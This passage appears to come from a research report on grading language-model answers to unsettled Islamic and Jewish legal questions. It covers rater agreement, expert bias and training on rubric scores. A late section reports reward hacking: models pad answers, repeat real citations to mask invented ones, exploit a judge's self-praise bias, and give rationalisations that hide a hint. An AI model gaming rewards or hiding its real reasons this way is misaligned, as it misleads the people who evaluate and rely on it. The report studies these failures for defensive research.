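| Whether a step is present | Raina and colleagues | 97% raw, kappa 0.14 |
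| Whether issues are present and match the court's conclusions | Lee and colleagues | alpha 0.87 |
| Whether the content is correct, after splitting | Enguehard and colleagues | 88% raw |
| How comprehensive each step is | Raina and colleagues | alpha 0.09 |
| Facts, citations and analysis | Chlapanis and colleagues | alpha 0.74 |
| Quality of the whole answer | Fan and colleagues | weighted kappa 0.49 |
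| Quality of the whole solution | Nagl and colleagues | reliability about 0.64 for one reviewer |

Whether agreement appears to rise or fall from one kind of judgement to another depends on which studies are compared. Alpha is 0.87 for issues and 0.74 for the Greek marks, and the Swiss kappa for whole answers is 0.49, but these studies also differ in almost everything else that affects agreement, including the raters' experience, the length of the scale and the range of answers. The two alphas for marking individual points or steps as good or bad, 0.74 and 0.09, are much further apart than most of the figures for different kinds of judgement.

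Comparisons within a single study are more informative, because the raters and answers stay the same. In the European Court study, the corrected figures are 0.14 for presence, 0.09 for comprehensiveness and 0.11 for the conciseness of the whole assessment. All are too close to zero to show a trend. Raw agreement falls from 97% for presence to 87% for comprehensiveness, even though scores one point apart count as agreement for comprehensiveness. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since raters have more ways to disagree on a five-point scale than on a yes-or-no question.

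The contract study gives clearer support because the same experts agreed much more about whether an answer was correct than about whether it was relevant and complete, with or without splitting. However, neither judgment is quite the same as judging how well an answer is argued.

LEGIT offers indirect evidence. Lee and colleagues had ten language models judge the same answers twice, once issue by issue and once with a single score from 0 to 10. The models agreed with each other more when they worked issue by issue, even though they could read the court's full judgment when giving the single score. This supports itemised rubrics for LLM judges, but no lawyers took part in the comparison. Some of the increase in agreement may also come from the five points for the final order.

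The expected fall is therefore plausible but unproven. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that raters agree more when they can check a specific item against a specific reference. In a rubric for Amina's swap, "cites al-Sarakhsi on copper coins" should get more consistent marks than "answers the objection about silver and iron convincingly", and both should get more consistent marks than the whole derivation scored out of ten.

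To test this properly, researchers could have the same jurists make all three kinds of judgement about the same answers. They would need to choose the answers so that about half fail each criterion. Otherwise, even jurists who recognise a missing reply to an objection could have a kappa near zero.

### When the reference already contains a verdict

The references that help raters agree often contain a verdict. LEGIT's rubrics come from court judgments. An answer earns five points for the final order, up to three for reaching the court's conclusions on individual issues, and only two for identifying those issues. Lee and colleagues also left out judgments in which the law gives the judge discretion, such as choosing a prison sentence within a range. So the lawyers agreed strongly on cases where a court had already answered every question in the rubric.

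The Greek lawyers graded against a model solution to each exam question. The German rubric gives 20 of its 100 points for the correct result, and Nagl and colleagues supplied a reference solution for each case. In the Swiss study, the LLM judge follows model answers by the professors who set the exams. In the contract study, raters can instead check an answer against the contract itself, which is closer to checking an answer's account of a hadith against the hadith's text than to grading an open legal argument.

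A reference answer can influence marks for reasoning even when raters don't score the verdict. The law students in the European Court study saw the Court's own assessment next to the model's. One case, *Tergek v Türkiye*, concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages, and found the restriction proportionate. Two of GPT-5.4's assessments missed this point and got low marks for their analysis of necessity. A rater who had not read the Court's reasoning might have missed it too, and might have rated them higher.

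There is some evidence that the verdict did not sway the students much. Assessments that predicted the Court's ruling correctly averaged 4.27 out of 5 for comprehensiveness, and those that predicted it wrongly averaged 4.20. But the model was right about four times in five, which left few wrong predictions to compare, and the marks were very noisy, so the comparison could have revealed only a large bias.

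A rubric for an unsettled question cannot be based on a court judgment, and a model answer from one jurist would bias grading toward that jurist's verdict. Raters could instead use a neutral list of recognised causes, objections and texts, but they may well agree less than they would with a model answer, because the list leaves more for them to judge. A pilot could measure the difference by giving some jurists the list and others a model answer. If those with the model answer agree much more closely, some of their agreement probably comes from checking answers against the same verdict.

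The jurists would also need to practise together. Piccioli and colleagues had their two tax-law experts develop guidelines together on one set of judgments, then annotate 20 others independently. In religious law, the practice answers should include strong arguments for both verdicts, so the jurists learn to apply the criteria to reasoning whose conclusion they reject.

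## Whether experts agree more on reasoning than on verdicts

The case for process grading depends partly on whether experts agree more about reasoning than about the right answer. The agreement figures from secular law measure only how closely experts' marks for reasoning match, so they don't show whether the same experts would have agreed any less about the answer. If muftis who disagree about Amina's swap still give a derivation the same marks, those marks are a better basis for comparing models than the muftis' verdicts. If their marks differ as much as their verdicts do, a rubric only replaces a dispute about the conclusion with one about the criteria.

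### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison needs the same raters, answers and scale. Suppose twelve muftis read a large set of answers. For each answer, each mufti marks yes or no for whether the verdict is right and whether the derivation is sound. The hypothesis is that, after correction for chance, the muftis agree more on soundness than on verdicts. Comparing a kappa for verdicts from one study with an alpha for reasoning from another can't test this, because both coefficients depend heavily on how varied the answers are.

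The choice of questions could also decide the result in advance. If the muftis split six to six on a question, two of them picked at random share a verdict 45% of the time. If they split eleven to one, the figure is 83%. A researcher who used only evenly split questions would find little agreement on verdicts, and even mediocre agreement on reasoning would look high by comparison. A fairer test would use questions that weren't selected for being controversial, such as all the new questions a fatwa council received in one year.

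No published study appears to have tested whether muftis or rabbis agree more on reasoning than on verdicts. *FaithfulBench* (2026), which tests whether AI counsel upholds or undermines the faith a user professes, comes fairly close. For Sunni Islam, Judaism and Catholicism, a reviewer competent in the tradition read a sample of ten scenarios and approved or flagged the LLM judges' verdicts. But only language models scored the answers, and each of these traditions had only one reviewer, so the study can't show whether reviewers would agree with each other. *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* compares GPT-4o's fatwas on yoga, a disputed subject, with those of Islamic institutions and scholars. One author made the comparison, so it can't show agreement between reviewers either.

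*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement in secular law on questions that often have no single right answer. Sixteen American professors of contract law, who all teach from the same casebook, wrote and answered questions of the kind students ask in office hours. They then read pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one they would rather give a student, making 2,918 choices. They preferred a model's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time.

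When two professors compared the same pair of answers, one by Gemini 2.5 Pro and one by a colleague, they made the same choice about 77% of the time on policy questions and about 65% of the time on hypotheticals, which ask how the law applies to a short set of facts. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors shared a professional standard. The policy figure supports this, but the figure for hypotheticals, which are the closest equivalent to a request for a fatwa, hardly does. Gemini won about 74% of its comparisons on hypotheticals, and two professors who each chose it at that rate regardless of the pair would agree about 62% of the time. The study used a more lenient baseline, the smallest agreement that Gemini's win rates allow.

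The professors also gave only one judgement per pair, so it is unclear whether a professor preferred an answer because it was better argued or because its conclusion was right.

### Why experts might agree more on reasoning

One argument for the hypothesis is that experts who disagree about a case have still learned the same method. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) develop this idea for American judges in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*. They take the term "situation sense" from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who used it for a trained ability to see which features of a case matter. They predict that a judge who would have decided a case differently will still recognise the decision as valid if it rests on legally relevant considerations.

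That prediction closely resembles the hypothesis about muftis and rabbis. Muslim jurists who study the classical debate manuals learn the same objections to an analogy. A Hanafi and a Shafi'i should therefore both notice when an answer gives no evidence for the operative cause it relies on.

Marking steps separately could also produce more agreement than marking verdicts simply because a verdict depends on several steps, even if no jurist is especially fair-minded. Suppose two jurists agree on each of five steps 90% of the time, and disagreement at one step doesn't affect the others. They will agree on all five steps only 59% of the time. They will share a verdict more often than that, because people can reach the same conclusion by different routes, but possibly less often than they agree on any one step. This argument doesn't apply to a single mark for the whole derivation, because every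 disputed step can affect that mark.

### Why they might agree more on verdicts

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the opposite pattern in his 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, in which people often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Most people may want to protect endangered species, for instance, but some believe humans have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Sunstein thought that judges who must decide cases together often do well to agree on the result and leave the deeper reasons open. Such a panel would agree less if it were asked to agree on the reasons.

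Amina's swap could produce such a panel, with every expert permitting the delay for a different reason. A Hanafi could permit it because nobody sells bitcoin by weight, a Shafi'i because the usury rule for money covers only gold and silver, and a Zahiri because bitcoin is not among the six commodities in the hadith.

However, Sunstein was writing about people's own reasons, while a grader only has to judge how well someone else has argued. Disagreement about reasons is a serious problem for a criterion such as "identifies the correct operative cause", but much less so for "gives evidence for the cause it names".

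Experts also disagree about reasoning when their schools dispute which methods are valid. A Zahiri expert rejects analogy, so he might fail a Hanafi's derivation even though he accepts its verdict. Experts may therefore agree more on reasoning than on verdicts within a school, but less across schools.

Sunstein also noted that people can accept a principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but they disagree about abortion. Likewise, Muslim jurists agree that necessity can make forbidden things permissible but may disagree about whether a patient on dialysis is in a state of necessity. Both patterns are common, so only measurement can show which occurs more often among experts grading religious-law answers.

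### Three jurists and two premises

Even when every jurist reasons consistently, their combined judgements can be inconsistent, a problem now known as the discursive dilemma. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in courts with several judges, and Christian List and Philip Pettit later generalised it.

Suppose three jurists agree that the delay in Amina's swap is forbidden only if two premises are true. The first is that the rule for gold and silver extends to anything people use as money. The second is that bitcoin and ether are money. Yusuf accepts both premises. Maryam accepts the first but thinks cryptocurrency prices move too sharply for the coins to be money. Hasan accepts that people use both coins as money but confines the rule to gold and silver.

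| Jurist | Does the rule extend to all money? | Are bitcoin and ether money? | Is the delay forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yusuf | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maryam | Yes | No | No |
| Hasan | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, and together the premises imply that the delay is forbidden. Yet a majority thinks it is permitted.

Suppose the three jurists grade an answer that forbids the delay based on both premises. If they vote on each premise separately, both pass by two votes to one and the answer gets full marks. If they vote on the derivation as a whole, it fails by two votes to one, because Maryam and Hasan each reject one premise. The score therefore depends on the method of combining marks. Researchers should choose that method before they see any marks, and publish each rater's marks so that others can try the other method.

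In the example, the jurists agree no more on the premises than on the verdict. On each premise, only one of the three pairs of jurists agrees, and the same is true of the verdict. Maryam and Hasan, who share a verdict, disagree about both premises, much as Sunstein would expect.

The whole panel could agree on a criterion that requires only that the answer give evidence for each premise, since Maryam can recognize evidence she doesn't find convincing. But a high score would then mean only that the answer had argued for its premises, not that the panel accepted them.

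### Does a rater's own verdict colour the grade?

Raters could also disagree about reasoning because each favours arguments for their own verdict. Psychologists use the term *belief bias* for the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In a well-known 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed logically from premises. For example, the premises "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive" imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe, but they don't imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is obviously true.

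| Argument | Accepted when the conclusion was believable | Accepted when it was unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

People accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions more often than valid arguments for unbelievable ones. Believability made a bigger difference for invalid arguments (61 points) than for valid ones (33 points). If jurists grade the same way, the greatest danger is that they will overlook faults in an argument for a verdict they already hold. A study that used only strong answers would miss most of this effect.

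Legal arguments are rarely as tidy as syllogisms. A 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper was closer to the grading of paired answers. Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side thought the study that supported its own view was more convincing and better conducted. The researchers varied which method was paired with which finding, so the quality of the methods can't explain the result.

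Neither experiment tested experts. Kahan and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which Eileen Braman and Thomas Nelson examined how people judge analogies in discrimination disputes and found no sign that legal training reduced the bias. Kahan and colleagues object that experiments on the public and law students are weak evidence about experienced judges, and they ran their own experiment to learn more about them.

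### Judges, lawyers and the public

The participants were 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Each answered a few questions about their political values and then decided two invented cases with ambiguous statutes.

In one case, people had left reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, and participants decided whether this broke a law against littering. Some participants read that the people were helping immigrants, and others read that they were construction workers. In the other case, a police officer gave a family-planning centre confidential information about a job applicant who was secretly an activist for the opposite side of the abortion debate. The centre was pro-life in one version and pro-choice in the other. Both versions of each case raised the same legal question, so a participant's politics should have made no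 difference.

Among the public, verdicts varied greatly with political values. Of those who favoured social hierarchy and individual responsibility, 77% found a littering violation by the immigrant-aid group but only 41% found one by the construction workers. Among people with the opposite values, the figures were 52% and 74%. Kahan and colleagues combined the two cases to estimate how much more likely participants were to find a violation when it suited their values.

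| Group | Effect of values on the verdict, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Public | 22 (±6) |
| Law students | 12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | 2 (±14) |
| Judges | −5 (±12) |

The judges were as divided as the public over the risks of climate change and legal marijuana, so they had strong political views but seem to have kept them out of the legal problems. The evidence isn't strong enough to rule out a small bias. By the study's calculation, the judges' results were 20 times as likely with no effect of their values as with a 10-point effect, but only 2.7 times as likely as with a 5-point effect. The estimate for students is too uncertain to show whether they were unbiased or as biased as the public.

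This is encouraging for process grading, but the experiment measured verdicts. Kahan and colleagues did not ask the judges to grade an opinion they disagreed with, so their prediction that judges would recognise such an opinion as valid remains untested.

The lawyers and judges largely agreed on the verdicts even though the statutes were ambiguous, which counts against the hypothesis. In the police case, at least 82% of the lawyers in each political group the study compared found a violation, whichever version they read. If experts already agree this much on verdicts, their agreement on reasoning can't be much higher.

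The judges' restraint also probably would not carry over to muftis grading across schools. American judges are trained to ignore their politics in a littering case, where politics are supposed to be irrelevant, whereas a mufti is trained to apply his school's views on analogy and its ranking of interests. Kahan and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci that illustrates the difference. Judges' politics did not affect whether they admitted evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime, but did affect whether they thought the penalty constitutional. Kahan and colleagues reply that the constitutional question itself calls for a moral judgement.

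That reply is reasonable, but it also means professional training may help raters least when they judge how an answer weighs harm and benefit. Whether a longer life outweighs the ban on pigs is part of the legal question, so a mufti can't set aside his view of it as he could his view of marijuana.

### Broyde's test

In 2023, Broyde tested ChatGPT 4.0 on whether a *kohen* in a same-sex marriage may give the priestly blessing. This is the best-documented case of an expert grading a model's reasoning on an unsettled religious question. Broyde had already written an article concluding that Jewish law permits it and that authorities could forbid it only as an exceptional measure. He uploaded the article's Hebrew sources one at a time, had the model translate them, and asked for its view in about 500 words.

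According to ChatGPT's first answer, a sin does not usually disqualify a priest from giving the blessing. Exceptions include sins specific to the priesthood, such as marrying a woman whom priests may not marry. Same-sex relations are a serious transgression but do not change a man's status, so he "may technically still be allowed" to give the blessing. Broyde asked it to try again, and the second answer was clearer that the ban on same-sex relations applies to all Jewish men, not just priests.

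He then asked for a more complex analysis, which reached no conclusion, and for an essay of about 2,500 words, which suggested that many authorities would consider the man ineligible. Finally, he asked for the strongest case for prohibition. ChatGPT argued that the man publicly violates the Torah and that letting him bless the congregation might look like approval of his marriage.

Broyde rated the first answer good, the second better and the long essay less good. He also praised the case for prohibition. The essay leaned away from his own verdict, and he graded it lower than the two answers that supported that verdict, but this isn't necessarily bias. The essay attributed its main positions to "some interpretations" and "another opinion" without naming the authorities he had supplied, which is a fault whichever verdict one favors.

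His praise for the case for prohibition is some evidence that an expert can credit reasoning he rejects. But he particularly liked the point about seeming to approve of the marriage, which he interpreted as a protective ban, the one ground for prohibition that his own article accepted. He noted that the model had stretched the Talmudic concept of *marit ayin*, which concerns permitted acts that look forbidden, but he still found the result impressive.

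He did not mention that the model misused one of its sources. It cited Berakhot 32a for the claim that various transgressions disqualify priests from giving the blessing, but the relevant passage is on 32b and concerns a priest who has killed someone, so it doesn't support such a broad claim. A rubric with a criterion for accurate citations would have made this error harder to overlook.

Broyde's colleague Paul Wolpe asked ChatGPT the same question without giving it the sources. Broyde considered the answer almost worthless as Jewish law because it cited no texts and only contrasted traditional and progressive opinions. He took the difference as evidence that the model had reasoned from the texts he gave it.

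Broyde's friend Steven Weiner was more sceptical. There are vast numbers of sources on the blessing and on homosexuality, and Broyde had picked out the few that mattered. In Weiner's view, this made the task more like reading comprehension than the work Broyde had done. A model that had to find its own sources might have produced much less promising arguments. Broyde agreed that the selection was a huge help, but said ChatGPT had still analysed the sources and added to them. He expected such help to matter less as models gained access to more texts.

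Weiner's objection is good, and Wolpe's result supports it at least as well as it supports Broyde. The result shows that the sources were essential, but not that the model could have found them. To test that, someone would have to give a model a large library of responsa and let it search.

The selection of texts may also have influenced the model's verdict. Broyde had collected them for an article that argues for permission, and he notes that three of them seem to permit the blessing unless the priest's relationship is one forbidden specifically to priests. A model that only summarised them would probably have reached his conclusion. The answers he praised most therefore drew on his sources and agreed with his published view. RavGPT's answer, which he rejected as plainly wrong, did neither. He also knew he was reading a model's work, and nobody else graded the answers. His test is a useful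 demonstration of what the model could do, but it can't show whether his own verdict affected his grades.

### A study that could decide the question

Researchers could test the raters with the same kind of paired answers that would test a rubric for bias. For each of thirty new questions from a fatwa council's files, they would ask one jurist on each side to write a strong answer, with both answers the same length. Two other jurists, one from each side, would review each pair, and the researchers would replace any pair that either jurist thought unequal in quality. An editor would then make a weaker copy of each answer by introducing one fault, such as removing the evidence for the operative cause. This would give four answers per question, or 120 in all.

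Twenty-four muftis would act as raters. Twelve would be Hanafis, and the other twelve would be three from each of the four Sunni schools. If shared training produces agreement, the Hanafi panel should agree more about reasoning than the mixed panel. Researchers could run the same study with one panel of rabbis from a single community and another from several.

Several weeks before grading, each rater would record their verdict on every question and how sure they were of it. They would then grade one permissive and one prohibitive answer to each question, on different days, and would be randomly assigned the strong or weak version of each. They would mark whether the verdict was right, whether the derivation was sound, and whether the answer met each criterion. Each rater would grade sixty answers, which would take ten hours at ten minutes per answer. Stating a verdict in advance might make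 raters defend it, so a few extra raters should give theirs only after grading.

The recorded verdicts would let researchers compare how raters on opposite sides mark the same answer. The table shows an invented result.

| Strong answer | Called sound by raters who would permit | Called sound by raters who would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | 80% | 60% |
| Forbids | 60% | 80% |

If the panel is evenly split, both answers average 70%, and a comparison of averages like MoReBench's would show no bias. Comparing grades within each row shows a gap of 20 points. A difference in quality between the answers can't explain this gap, because everyone in a row graded the same answer.

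Even then, bias might not explain the gap. A mufti who sees a real flaw in the argument for permission has good reason both to forbid the act and to mark that argument down. Marks on simple factual criteria would help distinguish the two explanations. Raters may honestly disagree about whether an answer replies convincingly to an objection, but they should agree on whether it replies at all. If raters who favour permission overlook a missing reply in permissive answers more often than other raters do, their verdict is probably affecting how they read.

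These specially written answers would test the main hypothesis poorly, because the researchers decide how obvious the faults are. Almost any panel would agree that an answer with no operative cause is unsound. The muftis should therefore also grade answers that models of varying ability wrote to the same questions. Where possible, each question should have two such answers that reach opposite verdicts. Researchers could then calculate, for each panel, one kappa for the verdict marks and another for the soundness marks. They should decide beforehand how large a difference between the two would matter.

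The extra answers would double the grading time to about twenty hours per rater, which is a lot to ask of senior muftis. A ten-question pilot would be more realistic. It could detect a large effect of raters' own verdicts, but probably not a small difference between the kappas.

If agreement was higher on the soundness marks than on the verdict marks within both panels, a mixed panel could grade answers from any Sunni school. If it was higher only among the Hanafis, researchers should have each answer graded by jurists of the school it follows. If it was higher in neither panel, a rubric could still help explain why an answer is poor, but it would be no more reliable than asking the muftis for their verdicts.

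High agreement on soundness could still be misleading if most of a panel held the same verdict, because the raters might all be rewarding answers that reached it. Researchers should also calculate agreement between raters who hold opposite verdicts, since a shared verdict can't explain their agreement.

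## What happens when a model is trained on rubric scores

A rubric that works well for comparing finished models may still be a poor training target, because training pushes a model towards anything that raises its score, including tricks the rubric's author never considered. Nobody appears to have published a training experiment with a religious-law rubric, so the evidence comes from medicine, science and secular law.

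### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. For a math problem, the reward can be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used rubric scores as rewards for questions in medicine and science.

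A language model wrote a rubric for each question, usually from a reference answer, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In one version, the judge marked every criterion, and the reward was the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight, as in MoReBench. In another, which worked slightly better, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

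The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with the others written for the same question:

(reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The model becomes more likely to write answers with a positive result and less likely to write those with a negative one. Under the rubric for Amina's swap, the permissive answer scored 12/14 and the prohibitive answer, which included an invented quotation, scored 10/14. If these were the only two answers in the group, their results would be +1 and −1. HealthBench's formula would give the same results because it only rescales the scores. MoReBench's printed formula, read literally, would reverse the signs and train the model to invent quotations.

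The division also magnifies small differences. If 16 answers differ only in whether they mention one optional point, that point alone determines what the model learns from them.

Gunjal and colleagues tested several kinds of reward on HealthBench's medical questions. A model trained on ratings without a rubric scored 23.9%, and one trained on ratings based on comparison with a reference answer scored 31.7%. Models trained with rubrics scored 35.9% when the rubrics were written from reference answers, 34.8% when humans wrote them, and only 32.0% when a model wrote them without seeing a reference answer. An unsettled question has no reference answer, so these results favour having jurists write the rubric.

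Many of the criteria contain the answer, so these results don't show that a rubric which ignores the verdict works equally well. One medical rubric, for example, requires the response to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in the main evaluation, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that judge scores highly. The models also improved on a multiple-choice science test, which is harder to explain that way.

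### Balancing rewards for legal reasoning

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on Chinese court cases in two stages. In the first, the model imitated worked examples whose reasoning was about four times as long as the final answer. Hu and colleagues gave the reasoning and the answer equal total weight so that the reasoning would not dominate training.

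The second stage used reinforcement learning. The main reward measured whether the model's answer matched the known legal outcome. Six auxiliary rewards, active one at a time, checked things such as format, whether cited statutes exist and whether they support the conclusion. When an auxiliary reward stopped improving the model's score on a separate set of cases, the system switched it off and restored the best earlier version of the model.

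The average score on a test of real cases rose from 0.641 to 0.767 after imitation and to 0.779 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave 0.768 with the main reward alone and 0.767 with all the rewards at once. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitation, and the auxiliary rewards helped only when the system managed their timing, and then only slightly.

Gemini 3 Pro also rated the trained model's reasoning more helpful than DeepSeek-R1's in 70% of cases, compared with 18% for the original Qwen3. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of legally trained annotators (kappa 0.76). But Gemini was given the correct answers for these comparisons, and it had also supplied two of the auxiliary rewards during training.

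This method would be hard to transfer to unsettled questions because both the main reward and the decision to switch off an auxiliary reward depend on known outcomes. A developer could reward known outcomes on settled questions and use rubrics for unsettled ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which a similar mixture outperformed either kind of reward alone. However, the model might learn to repeat established rulings when it should extend them.

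### Covering every criterion at length

The easiest way to satisfy a long checklist is to write a long answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with a fairly reliable judge. Three stronger models then compared its answers with those of the original model. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

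On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including specific content and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Their analysis shows only a correlation, but the explanation is plausible. The rubric for Amina's swap has a similar imbalance, since 11 of its 14 points reward things an answer should include.

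Criteria about sources can fail in a similar way. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of keeping one auxiliary reward on throughout training. This reward measured the share of an answer's statute citations that were genuine.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Reward always on | Reward switched off when it stopped helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for genuine citations | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
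| Citations per answer | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Score for applying the right statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |

The model had learned to repeat genuine citations. An answer that cites one real statute and one invented one scores 50%, but if it cites the real one nine times, it scores 90% with the invented one still in it. A fiqh rubric with the same flaw would reward a model for citing al-Sarakhsi nine times. Counting each source once would prevent this, and failing any answer that invents scripture would stop genuine citations from offsetting a false hadith.

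### Satisfying a judge that experts would overrule

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained models with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini. At regular intervals, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that all three stronger models rejected. This share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the better judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The medical pattern with GPT-4o-mini also appeared in models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

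The judge accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited them with claims they had not made, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Most of these errors would be easy to make with a fiqh rubric. If an answer said "usury applies because bitcoin is money", a judge might mark both the operative cause and the evidence for it as present, although the answer gives no evidence.

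The stronger models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agreed with each other, but they were not human experts, so the evidence shows only indirectly that experts would overrule the judge. In religious law, nobody has measured how often jurists would reject an LLM judge's marks, or whether that rate rises during training.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. Models learned to exploit the bias in six of eight experiments. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised a small model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Training with a judge that preferred pious phrases or a confident tone could similarly worsen answers about religious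 law.

### Arguing backwards from a verdict

A model can also choose a verdict and then look for reasons that will earn points, and some training methods may encourage this. To create the worked examples, Hu and colleagues gave another model a question and its answer and asked for the reasoning. They kept the reasoning if Qwen3 could reach the known answer from it. This removes unhelpful explanations, but it can teach the model to justify a conclusion someone else has already chosen.

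Rewarding consistency does not prevent this either. *JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for outcomes in Chinese criminal cases and for consistency among the facts, statutes, charge and sentence. The rewards correlated with legal experts' ratings at 0.64 to 0.72. But a model that chose the charge first and then found a matching statute would receive the same consistency reward as one that started from the statute.

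Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. Models sometimes switched to that option and wrote a justification that did not mention the hint. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity. These probes could predict such rationalising before the model had written any reasoning, and did so as well as a language model that read the full explanation.

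*Lie to Me* (2026) compared 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that they differ widely in how often they admit such influences. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests that a model might settle on an answer early because, if it is already confident, working everything out again wastes effort. The evidence that models settle early was weaker for the one reasoning model in that study. Probes had some success in reading its final answer, but altering its internal activity rarely changed that answer.

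A legal experiment came closer to testing what causes a model's verdict. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked models about the same facts from European human-rights cases under different articles of the Convention, such as whether the facts violated Article 8, on private life, and then whether they violated Article 3, on torture. Six models changed their verdict in 31% to 59% of these cases, although they almost always named the article they were asked about. The five models tested on reworded questions with the same meaning changed their verdict in 14% to 23% of cases.

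A model that kept its verdict did not necessarily ignore the article, because the facts could violate both articles or neither, as Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge. Verdicts changed even less often, at most 22% of the time, in a test that replaced the name of a US precedent with "Doe v. Roe". But the surrounding text stayed the same, so a good lawyer might also have kept their answer. The percentages are also imprecise, with only 30 cases per model.

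Written reasoning can also influence a verdict, as MoReBench showed by inserting opposing arguments. A derivation may therefore guide the verdict in some answers and have no effect in others, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone. None of these experiments compared models before and after training on a rubric, so they don't show whether such training makes the problem worse.

### Does it matter how the model reached its verdict?

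A jurist reviewing a single draft can mostly ignore whether the model reached its verdict before its reasoning. Muftis and rabbis may also sense the answer before they find the proof, and their colleagues judge the proof they publish. If a draft cites real sources, supports its operative cause and answers the main objections, its argument is just as strong even if the verdict came first.

The problem matters more when people use the model again. Suppose it forbids Amina's swap because bitcoin and ether are both money. A reader would then expect it to let her pay bitcoin now for a digital token that nobody uses as money and that will be delivered in thirty days. But if the model actually forbids anything that looks like cryptocurrency speculation, it will forbid that purchase too and give a different reason. Its first answer may deserve full marks and still mislead the reader about the next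 verdict.

A benchmark score has a similar limit. A model that writes good derivations for a hundred unsettled questions will probably write a good one for the next similar question, whether or not its reasons guide its verdicts. But the score does not show which verdict the model will reach, or whether it will treat two similar believers alike. That may be acceptable for a council that wants drafts for its members to review, but not for an app that gives rulings directly to the public.

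### Limiting length and varying the criteria

Using MoReBench's length correction as a reward would favour a single evasive sentence over a careful answer. A fixed word limit is safer and easy to enforce, but it may leave no room for a reply to a serious objection. It also doesn't stop a model from filling the space with undeveloped points. Criteria that penalise irrelevant or false claims address this more directly, but they have to be well written. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the trained model's score did not change. They suspect that the model-written pitfalls were too vague to be useful.

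Changing the criteria during training works better than hiding the rubric, which doesn't help because the model usually never sees it and learns from the rewards alone. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. A cheap judge provided the rewards, and a stronger one checked progress on separate questions.

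Dropout slows the decline in scores but does not stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, to about 46%. With dropout, it fell 16 to 18 points, to about 53%. In medicine, dropout helped by only 1 or 2 points.

Randomly dropping criteria during training needs no extra calls to the judge. But if training on Amina's swap left out half of the criteria at random, the penalty for invented sources would disappear about half the time. Dropout should therefore apply only to the other criteria, so that such penalties always stay in place. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. Developers could combine the two methods.

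A better judge also helps, but the stronger judge in Yang and colleagues' study cost 20 times as much as the cheap one, so they used it only every 20 steps. That was often enough to show when the model's answers began to get worse. A religious-law project could similarly have jurists grade a small sample of answers at longer intervals. Some of the jurists' criteria should never appear in the training rubric, so that the model cannot have learned to satisfy them. This would take more of the jurists' time, and developers would have to stop training when the jurists' marks fell, even if the reward was still rising.

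### Changing one fact

A researcher can check whether a verdict depends on its stated cause by changing a fact that matters to that cause and asking the question again. This resembles the jurists' search for co-variation, but it tests the model's behaviour rather than the law.

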